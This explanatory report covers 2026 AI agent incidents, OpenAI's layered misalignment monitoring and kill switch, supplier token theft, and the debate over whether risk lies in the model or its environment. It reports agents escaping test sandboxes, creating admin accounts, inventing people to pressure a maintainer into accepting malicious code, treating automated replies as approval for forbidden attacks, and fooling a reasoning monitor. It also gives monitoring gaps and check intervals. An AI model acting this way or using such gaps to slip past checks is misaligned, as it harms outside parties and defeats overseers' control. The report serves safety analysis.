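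### OpenAI's changes since August

OpenAI's first change was to extend this monitoring. Since August, it has required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also monitors all other tool use by GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model that was unreleased at the time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In its incident report, it also promised to set out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may pause a run. Carlucci and colleagues had found gaps in the public documents on much the same points, which suggests that OpenAI's internal procedures had gaps there too.

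OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the monitoring system. It has four layers, each examining fewer cases than the one before but in more detail. First, small classifiers look for warning patterns in the model's internal activity. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a final automated step compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

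Major training runs and internal use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex skip the first layer and go straight to the reviewing model. NDTV Profit reports that this model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Since a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. At the July rate, about 80 actions could still occur between checks.

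OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the point when they had broken into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the same incident. The replay may also count from a later escape, because OpenAI's own timeline puts agents on the internet about three days before the break-in.

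The escape on 20 September was a better test, since nobody had planned it. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. California alleges in its complaint that the run continued for two more hours. If so, the remaining delay came from deciding what to do and stopping the run. At the July rate, two hours would allow more than 300 actions. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as it disclosed in November.

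Control Room handles the last step. When a person or a monitoring system orders a job to stop, Control Room refuses all further requests for model output under that job's ID. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the maximum delay as 35 seconds. Raj explains that the delay occurs because the system briefly stores earlier authorisations to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room itself fails, no research job can get model output. An outage would therefore disrupt research, but an agent couldn't escape control by disabling the system.

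Cutting off the model doesn't undo what it has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program behind a stopped job may keep running. A script an agent started elsewhere could also continue, and a credential it copied stays valid until somebody revokes it. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 repositories they had used for messages.

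Few of these claims have any outside confirmation.

| Change or result | What OpenAI reports | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Wider monitoring, August to October | Covers all major training runs and evaluations, and internal use of Codex | None yet; METR is due to examine monitoring |
| New rules for escalation, August | Defines who must respond and who may pause a run | None |
| Replay of the July attack, October | Alert about 30 minutes after the escape | None |
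| Escape on 20 September | Flagged within 15 minutes | California's complaint also says minutes, but adds two hours before the run stopped |
| Control Room, November | Stops model output within 35 seconds | None; OpenAI has published no figures on use or false alarms |

The complaint isn't fully independent either, since its account may come from what OpenAI told investigators. CrowdStrike helped validate findings about the July attack, which is not the same as testing the new monitors.

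More evidence should come from agreements that OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess monitoring and alignment, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will see selected models, the behaviour that monitors flagged and records of how staff intervened, and will judge whether the safeguards would catch a model secretly working against its developer. The intervention records may be especially useful because they could show how long staff took to decide.

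## Connections to wider IT and to suppliers

An operator can monitor its own agents closely and still see little of what happens at the companies it connects them to. A business that buys an AI assistant usually links it to customer records, mail and files on other firms' servers. It does this through connectors, which are programs that hold a credential for another system and exchange requests and data with it. Even if each system is reasonably secure on its own, an intruder in one can use the connection to get into the next.

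### How connections add risk

Two systems can look separate on a network diagram and still depend on the same service. OpenAI's sandboxes, for example, all depended on Artifactory. In *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, Borah (2026) points out that Artifactory had broader access than it needed.

Most connectors to business software use OAuth, a standard that lets an administrator give one application access to another without sharing a password. The administrator approves the connection once, and the application then presents a token with each request. Many of the defences around business software are designed for human users, who type a password, confirm the login on a phone and attract attention if they log in from an unusual place. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) warns that a malicious application bypasses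 many of these defences once somebody has approved it. Its activity can also look like that of a trusted integration, because the business platform itself issued the token. The warning concerns criminals who tricked staff over the phone, but a token stolen from a genuine application gives an attacker much the same advantages.

Older systems may also rely on people being slow. A dishonest employee would need weeks to copy thousands of support cases by hand, while a program can export them in minutes. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions originally applied only in the dashboard that people use.

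A company that connects a supplier's product to its systems also depends on that supplier's own suppliers. The company may have read the supplier's security report, but it probably doesn't know who can log in to the supplier's code repository.

### Counting what one connector can reach

Suppose a furniture retailer has nine systems: customer records, support mail, orders, shared files, payroll, a code repository, a release pipeline, the live website and backups. It adds a chat assistant to its website. The assistant's connector runs on a machine in the retailer's network and needs only the customer records. One possible chain of dependencies is:

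chat supplier → connector → customer records → password in a support case → release pipeline → live website

At first, all nine systems accept requests from any machine on the network, so an intruder who controls the connector can try stolen passwords on each of them and try to exploit known flaws.

The retailer then divides its network into three parts and blocks traffic between them. The sales part contains the customer records, support mail and orders; the office part contains shared files and payroll; and the engineering part contains the other four systems. The connector sits in the sales part, so it can now reach three systems instead of nine. If the retailer also limits the connector to the customer records, that number falls to one.

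That count covers only network routes. Suppose a developer once pasted the release pipeline's password into a support case, and the pipeline is a cloud service that accepts logins from anywhere. An intruder who reads the case can log in from outside and change the live website. This brings the total back to three, and dividing the retailer's network does not prevent it. The retailer would have to remove the password from its records or make the pipeline refuse logins from unknown places.

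### The theft of Drift's tokens

Something similar happened on a large scale in August 2025. Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many had connected it to Salesforce, a cloud service that stores customer records and support cases. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* reports that Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, based on a guide by Drift's owner, the sales software company Salesloft.

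The theft began with Salesloft's GitHub account. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that an intruder had access to the account from March to June 2025, downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. By early September, Salesloft had not explained how either break-in happened or why the tokens were in that environment.

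Google's investigators found that the thieves used Drift's tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). On 9 August the thieves also got into a very small number of Google mail accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

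The thieves queried records of customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. Larsen and colleagues believe the thieves mainly wanted credentials, since they searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) lost customers' contact details and the text of its support cases, though not the attachments. The thieves' final export took just over three minutes. Cloudflare then searched the same text and found 104 of its own access tokens, which customers may have pasted in while asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

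Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. Google estimated that the theft had potentially affected more than 700 organisations, while The Hacker News (2025) counted only 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by early September. According to *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025), the extortion group claimed to have stolen 1.5 billion records from 760 companies. Google's figure may include companies that lost nothing, and the count of 22 omits any that did not disclose an impact. Cloudflare also reported hundreds of affected organisations, so several hundred victims is a reasonable estimate. The only source for the number of records is ShinyHunters, which was trying to extort the companies.

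None of these accounts attributes any of the failure to Drift's language model. The thieves presented the tokens directly to Salesforce, so they did not need to message the chatbot or plant text for it to read. SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft attributed the breach to its compromised GitHub account, not to a weakness in Drift. Salesloft has an interest in protecting its product's reputation, and keeping so many customers' tokens where an intruder could take them was surely a weakness, whether in Drift or elsewhere. But the thieves would have obtained the same data if Drift had been a plain contact form with the same tokens, so safer behaviour by the model would not have helped.

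### Companies with narrower connections

Okta, which sells login and identity services, also used Drift, but it had set its Salesforce account to accept the connection only from a list of known network addresses. Okta says in *The Salesloft incident* that someone tried a stolen token against this account and failed, whereas the same kind of token opened Cloudflare's support cases. Okta sells security, so it has an interest in reporting this, but its claim is specific and the mechanism is simple.

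The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was unaffected but that one mailbox it had connected through Drift's email feature was exposed. Salesloft's main platform was separate from Drift, and Google's incident response firm Mandiant confirmed that the intruder had not compromised the sales platform.

Few companies restrict addresses as Okta did. CyberScoop explains that somebody has to enter the addresses by hand, and every supplier in the chain has to provide information and support. The connection can also break when a supplier moves to new servers. In November 2025 thieves compromised Gainsight, another supplier of customer management software. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the controls Okta had required of its critical suppliers since late 2023 protected the company again.

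In April 2026 attackers broke into Vercel, a web hosting company, through another AI product. According to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026), they first compromised Context.ai, a tool used by a Vercel employee, and through it took over the employee's Google work account. From there they reached some of Vercel's internal systems and stored settings. Vercel encrypts settings marked as sensitive so that nobody can read them back, and it found no evidence that the attackers had obtained any of those. This protection depended on someone having marked each secret correctly. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) adds Vercel's estimate that the compromise of Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations.

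### Who was supposed to check

After the Drift theft, Salesforce said that its platform had no flaw, and Cloudflare's own services were intact. Cloudflare still accepted responsibility for the tools it had chosen, though it could hardly have inspected Salesloft's GitHub account. Cloudflare's customers had even less control. Anyone who pasted a token into a Cloudflare support case was also unknowingly trusting Salesforce, Salesloft and the companies that hosted Salesloft's code and data.

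Responsibility for an AI system divides in a similar way, and each party can easily leave a check to someone else.

| Party | What it controls | What it may assume that someone else is checking |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The model, its safeguards and the tests it commissions | That the contractor has closed the test network |
| Testing contractor | The machines and network used in a test | That the developer has confirmed what access the model should have |
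| Connector supplier | The place where customers' tokens are stored | That customers grant each token only what it needs |
| Cloud host | Its platform and the limits it offers on tokens | That customers have switched those limits on |
| Customer | Which data and tools it connects | That the supplier guards the tokens and the host would notice a huge export |

The first two rows describe roughly what happened between Anthropic and Irregular, neither of which knew that their test machines were online. The other three fit the Drift case. Customers could set Salesforce to accept a token only from certain IP addresses, but many probably never considered it.

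Gaps also appear while companies respond to a breach. Salesloft replaced the keys it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to revoke them at each outside service. Salesloft published a notice when it cut the Salesforce connections on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn until 23 August that the thieves had reached its data. Cloudflare warns that records of traffic between two outside suppliers are difficult to collect, so a customer may be unable to check for itself whether thieves reached its data.

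A supplier's safeguards can hinder a customer's investigation of an attack. Borah recounts that when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July 2026 attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the attack code. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines.

Written agreements can close some of these gaps. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance advises operators of critical infrastructure to agree roles with the maker of the AI system, the equipment supplier, and any company that installs or manages the system. It also advises them to state in cloud contracts who is responsible for access controls, audits and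 incident response, and to carry out security audits or obtain proof that the AI vendor does. The guidance doesn't cover testing contractors, but the same approach would work for them. Their contracts could name the person who tests outbound access before each run and require the developer to see the result.

### AI in industrial control systems

The guidance is about operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the gates of a dam or the pumps of a waterworks. Vinayak Godse, who heads the Data Security Council of India, gives several reasons these systems are harder to defend than office computers. They often keep few logs and can't run modern security software. Engineers use workstations that are outdated by office standards. Operators also delay patches because installing them may mean stopping production.

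Suppose an office patches its servers every month and a power plant patches its controllers only during a yearly shutdown. A flaw discovered at a random time stays open for an average of about 15 days in the office and about six months at the plant. The plant also keeps few logs, so it is less likely to notice someone exploiting the flaw in the meantime.

Mistakes also do more harm when an agent controls physical equipment. Railway could restore PocketOS's database, but a backup can't repair a burst boiler or heal an injured worker. Even a brief automatic pause, which is fine for an office agent, may be dangerous here, because a pump that stops at the wrong moment can cause an accident. An error rate that a company accepts for drafting emails may therefore be far too high for opening valves.

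Godse worries more that AI will help attackers understand industrial processes. He argues that in the past, breaking in was often easier than knowing what to do next, which required a process engineer. A model that can read wiring diagrams, manuals and control programs together could supply much of the engineer's knowledge. This is plausible, but his article is an opinion piece and cites no attack in which it has happened.

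Guidance from CISA and its partners concentrates on the operator's own use of AI. Its four principles are to understand the technology's particular risks, decide whether AI is the right tool, set up clear governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. It divides a plant into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models usually belong on the business side, where they can work on data exported from the plant. According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

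One of its examples is a model that predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days in advance and is meant to reduce downtime by 25%. Under the guidance, the plant would send sensor readings out to the model, preferably through a one-way transfer, and the model would have no lasting connection back into the control network. An engineer could check the model's maintenance recommendation against another measurement, such as vibration, and then put any work through the plant's normal change procedure. The logs would identify the model separately from people and ordinary machines. If the model's accuracy fell below a set threshold, the plant would go back to working without it.

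An intruder who took over the AI supplier in this arrangement could read the plant's data and falsify the predictions, but could not reach the generator's controls through the model. The collected readings are still worth stealing because they reveal how the plant operates. A false prediction could lead the plant to replace a good part or, worse, to keep running a failing one.

The guidance is more cautious about AI that directly controls equipment. It advises operators to limit such control unless a person is involved, and to set safety thresholds at which a person must step in. It acknowledges that problems can escalate before anyone notices. Some industrial processes are also too fast for a person to approve each step. For those, the safest design is probably to let the AI adjust settings only within limits that a conventional controller enforces. Staff also have to practise running the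 plant by hand, since CISA and its partners expect them to lose that skill if the AI usually does the work.

Suppliers can undermine these plans without the operator noticing. Some industrial devices now contain AI that needs an internet connection, so a replacement part may open a new route into the plant. Operators should ask whether the device can work without the connection, keep a list of all AI components and insist on being able to switch AI features off. The guidance is voluntary and does not test how well its measures work. It also notes that existing international AI standards were largely written for office IT.

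### When central integration helps

Fewer connections are not always safer, because without a common platform each department may buy its own tools, store its own tokens and keep its own logs, or keep no logs at all. In the Drift case, a central platform let Salesloft and Salesforce close the stolen Salesforce connections for every customer at once by revoking the tokens on 20 August. The thieves had deleted their export jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived and Cloudflare used them to reconstruct the theft. Both tasks would have taken far longer with hundreds of separate systems. The revocation still came two days after the last known export, so being able to revoke tokens quickly is much less useful without monitoring.

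Whether a central store of tokens is safer depends partly on how well the supplier protects it. Suppose 700 companies each keep their own token and each has a 1% chance of losing it in a given year. If one supplier keeps all the tokens and has a 0.1% chance of a break-in that exposes them, the average loss is lower:

separate storage: 700 × 0.01 = 7 tokens a year

central storage: 700 × 0.001 = 0.7 tokens a year

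But a break-in at the supplier exposes all 700 companies on the same day. A store that valuable also attracts more skilled thieves, so its risk may not stay at 0.1%. Using the supplier exposes fewer companies on average as long as its risk is below 1%, but a regulator who worries about many companies failing together might still prefer separate storage.

A company can get most of the benefit of centralisation without the concentrated risk by centralising its records and its ability to cut connections, but keeping credentials narrow. Okta's token was stored centrally with everyone else's, but it worked only from known addresses. Logs can travel in one direction, as the sensor readings do in the generator example, so a central team could watch every plant or agent without giving an intruder in the log store a way back into any of them.

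## Does the environment carry more risk than the model?

Most of the failures behind the 2026 incidents were ordinary, such as an overly broad token, a shared credential or an alert that nobody escalated. Many security specialists conclude that operators should worry less about the model and more about its environment. A practitioner argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* that the main security question is now what a system has the authority to do, rather than how intelligent it is.

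Stated exactly, the claim is that the operating environment accounts for more of the expected harm from AI agents than the model does. It rests on three premises:

- Recorded harm has mostly passed through ordinary failures of access.
- The same model is harmless or dangerous depending on what it can reach.
- Operators can fix environments with known methods, but nobody can guarantee how a model will behave.

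The record of past harm is weaker evidence than it appears about whether the environment or the model carries more risk. An agent can do harm only if something lets its request through, so every case of harm by an agent involves both a gap in the environment and a model that requested the harmful action. The theft of Drift's tokens is an exception, because no model took part. Most of the known cases also come from security tests with safeguards switched off, which is where developers have looked for them.

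A model's access affects the risk, since a model without tools can't delete a database. The choice of model may matter too, because an environment that is safe with one model may be unsafe with another.

Model behaviour seems hard to guarantee. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of one model's faulty reasoning and found no single cause, and its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes Anthropic's admission that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier model appeared only once staff were using it under monitoring. The institute therefore wants developers to rely less on pre-release tests and more on live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

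Known methods don't guarantee a safe environment either, as OpenAI found after repairing Artifactory in July. The third premise compares models as they are with environments in which everyone has applied the known methods correctly, but a fair comparison would also take environments as they are.

### Splitting a product

Expected loss is the average loss over many tasks. For a single task it is:

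expected loss = p × q × d

Here p is the chance that the agent attempts something harmful, q is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed, and d is the average damage when it does. Suppose a company gives its agents 100,000 tasks a year. They attempt something harmful in one task in 1,000, a fifth of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $50,000:

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $1,000,000

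Either a perfect environment (q = 0) or a perfect model (p = 0) would remove the whole loss of one million. In that sense, each is responsible for 100% of the loss, and the two shares add up to 200%.

Smaller improvements have the same problem. If the company halves both p and q, the loss falls by $750,000 to $250,000. If it improves the model first, that step saves $500,000 and improving the environment then saves $250,000. If it improves the environment first, the two amounts swap. Because the loss depends on p multiplied by q, neither improvement has a fixed share of the saving.

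"More risk" therefore has to mean something narrower, possibly that environments vary more than models do. Suppose the worst model the company might use attempts harm seven times as often as the best, and its loosest set-up lets through 100 times as many attempts as its tightest. The worst combination then lets through 700 times as many harmful attempts as the best. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, the environment accounts for about 70% of that gap. That share depends entirely on which models and set-ups the company compares.

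Money spent on the environment may also remove more risk than the same amount spent on the model. Suppose narrower tokens cost $20,000 in staff time and halve q, while a better-behaved model costs an extra $200,000 and halves p. Either step alone would save $500,000, so the company should start with the tokens, which cost less. But if 10,000 companies use the same model, narrowing tokens would cost them $200 million in total. The model's developer might achieve the same reduction for all of them with better training, perhaps for less.

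The claim could also be about the number of past incidents, but most of the known cases count equally on both sides.

### One environment, different models

The best evidence on how much models differ comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran several models on the same tests. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests. It later found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

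Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models had a similar number of runs, 43 for Mythos 5 and 35 for Sol, but many of the actions belonged together. It is fairer to count affected runs. There were ten, one of them Sol's, which leaves nine for Mythos 5:

Mythos 5: 9 / 43 ≈ 21%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 / 35 ≈ 3%

If both models were equally inclined to act this way and the runs were independent, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so one bad run may have led to others.

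The instructions also had gaps. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. If Mythos 5 had more of those runs than Sol, part of the difference between the two models would be due to the prompt. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

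A later experiment by Anthropic avoids this problem because every model started from the same point in a transcript of the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The other models had to continue work that Mythos 5 had started, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have reached that point on their own. It is still strong evidence that the choice of model matters.

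In September, AISI found another large difference, this time between OpenAI models in entirely simulated tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. The article doesn't give the number of runs, but the percentages would fit 14 and 3 out of 48. With that many runs, chance would seldom produce a gap that large.

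Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then rewrote the instructions so that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack. AISI had again switched off the cyber filters. AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation.

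In OpenAI's own test, the same two models ranked in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after the attack on Hugging Face, to see what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. If Astra ran with them, the test compared two environments as well as two models. Astra's training may also have covered situations like the one in July. If so, its perfect score would be weak evidence of how it behaves in other settings.

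Models therefore differ by a factor of roughly five to seven in AISI's tests and at least six in Anthropic's replays. But their ranking can change with the test, so a model has no single value of p that a buyer could look up.

### One model, different environments

In OpenAI's experiments, product instructions and software cut attacks on outside systems by a factor of more than 100. The company's research systems ran without them. The reduction is much larger than the differences between models, which suggests that risk varies more with the environment than with the model. This is only one preliminary result, though, from a company with an interest in showing that its products are safe.

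The result also doesn't fit the formula neatly, because instructions only make an attempt less likely. Much of the reduction was therefore probably in p, the factor that seems to belong to the model. AISI's incident suggests that the environment can also raise p, since AISI suspects that models are more likely to try forbidden solutions when a task is nearly impossible. A restriction that makes a task impossible might therefore lead to more harmful attempts while letting fewer of them succeed.

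How much a change in the environment helps depends on the model. Anthropic reran parts of its incidents with edited evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised. Mythos 5 hardly changed its actions when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Controls that check actions from outside the model are less sensitive to such differences. Anthropic found that the cyber filters it ships with another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, and that the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two of them. But one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's description of the systems as simulated.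 A check that relies on the model's own account can fail because of the same faulty reasoning that led to the attack.

### A security failure or an alignment failure

Alignment researchers study how reliably a model acts as people intend, including within the limits they set. They attribute the incidents of 2026 mainly to failures of the model, while security practitioners attribute them to companies that neglected basic precautions.

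Treating the problem as one of security leads to simpler, familiar remedies, such as least privilege and network segmentation. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, published in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models pursued the goals they were given and that the barriers around them were less reliable than expected. Public Digital (2026), a consultancy, calls the AISI incident "mundane" because AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off its filters. Willison likewise says AISI accidentally attacked other companies, which puts the responsibility on the operator.

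This convincingly explains who should have prevented the harm, but is less convincing about what went wrong. An employee who invented false identities to deceive a stranger couldn't excuse himself by saying the company's firewall had allowed it. Employers limit what staff can access, but they also expect good conduct within those limits, because no set of permissions rules out every harmful act.

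Anthropic has similarly revised its explanation of its own incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly referred to the real internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It now blames recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four, but adds that Claude should behave well when other protections fail.

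AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) makes the simulation excuse look even weaker. The researchers put the model back into simulated versions of the July test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited the summary of earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, and the rate of attacks didn't fall. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced problems in other developers' models. These experiments were also simulations, so they can't settle how the models would act towards real people.

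The two readings are compatible, and most of the incidents support both.

| Case | Would an ordinary control have prevented it? | Would another model have behaved better? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Yes, a narrower token | Unknown |
| Salesforce data stolen with Drift's tokens | Often; a list of permitted addresses protected Okta | No model took part |
| Mythos 5's package on PyPI | Yes, a closed network route | More often, judging by simulations |
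| AISI's tests in July | Probably, with tighter limits on internet access | Usually, judging by replays |

AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm regardless of how the model behaves, and that alignment failures also contributed to AISI's own incident.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and their colleagues also accept part of each view in an essay for AI as Normal Technology. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI took too few precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think 30-year-old security practice is enough, because controlling an agent that can plan and adapt is still a research problem. They expect it to remain manageable only if investment keeps up with the models. They also admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

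Advocates of control, meaning restrictions and checks outside the model, disagree with alignment researchers mainly about spending. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than the same amount spent on alignment. This "cheaper reduction" version of the claim seems the easiest to defend, because companies have left so many simple controls undone. Alignment researchers can reply that the advantage is temporary. They expect agents to get better at concealing their reasoning, which would make monitoring less reliable just as the damage from a missed attack increases.

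### Models that find the flaws themselves

That reply points to the most serious objection, which is that the claim treats q as a property of the environment, even though a more capable model can find weaknesses that a weaker one would miss. A network that is safe now may therefore become unsafe as models improve, even if nobody changes the network.

AISI has measured something close to this. In April 2026, it could not say whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because its simulated networks lacked active defenders and defensive tools. It then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

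AISI's Zero Energy network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for office work, administration and research, and protection software on its machines. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it did not contain a deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results that AISI published on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research area in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

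In the terms of the formula, q on this network went from about zero for Sol to about one for Astra. A company could therefore buy a better-behaved model and still end up with more risk. Suppose the company in the earlier example switches to a model that attempts harm half as often but succeeds in 60% of its attempts instead of 20%:

100,000 × 0.0005 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $1,500,000

The loss rises by half, although the company has not changed its environment and the new model makes fewer harmful attempts. The multiplication is still correct, but p and q can no longer be varied independently, because changing the model changes both.

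Defenders of the claim can point to the test's conditions. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, some standard Windows protections were off, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A misconfigured router also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the network's design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and said it gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Even so, he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

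The router mistake makes the models' success less impressive. But specialists had designed and reviewed this network to be hard to attack, and they still missed the error. Ordinary companies, with older systems and fewer specialists, probably have many more such errors.

Haigh's main answer is that defenders already have the means to protect themselves. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he concedes that only the urgency of his advice is new. For example, he wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. This supports the view that the environment is the right place to spend money. It also means that much of the objection holds, because a company that patched quickly enough last year may be too slow now without having become careless.

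Defenders can also use capable models to find their own mistakes before attackers do. In a case study from July, AISI had several models search its research platform for faulty settings. One found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data, which AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. The search cost less than £150. An attacker could have run the same search for the same price, but a system's owner can run it before anyone else has access and fix what it finds. However, the owner has to repeat the search for each new model, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the owner overlooked.

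The most durable reply is that reducing what an agent can reach still helps when nobody knows where the flaws are. Take the furniture retailer whose chat connector could at first reach nine systems and later only one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given system, and a stronger model has a 30% chance. If flaws in different systems are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is:

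| | Nine systems in reach | One system in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 61% | 10% |
| Stronger model | 1 − 0.7^9 ≈ 96% | 30% |

Limiting what the connector can reach cuts the risk by a factor of six with the weaker model, but only by about three with the stronger one. Even with that limit, the stronger model is three times as risky as the weaker one, so the retailer would need further protection, such as someone monitoring the system the connector can still reach or a delay before any irreversible action.

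Companies also face intruders who choose their own models and can remove the safeguards from any whose weights are public. Better behaviour in a company's own agents won't stop these intruders. The company can only make their attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging. Haigh, citing AISI, puts open-weight models four to six months behind the leading ones and expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

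## How critical-infrastructure cybersecurity rules work

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power grids, hospitals and payment networks, whose failure would seriously harm a country's safety, economy or public health. Governments have regulated the cybersecurity of these systems for years, through rules that vary in legal force. Most of the rules concern the operating environment, including who can log in, which networks connect and who must be told about a break-in.

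| Regime | Who it is for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | Companies that own or run the high-voltage grid in North America | Binding in the US, with audits and fines |
| IEC 62443 | Makers and users of industrial control systems | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Any organisation | Voluntary for companies |
| NIS2 | Companies in 18 sectors in the EU | Binding through each member state's own law |
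| CIRCIA | Companies in 16 sectors in the US | Reporting duties not yet in force in mid-November 2026 |
| DORA | EU financial companies and their most important technology suppliers | Directly binding |

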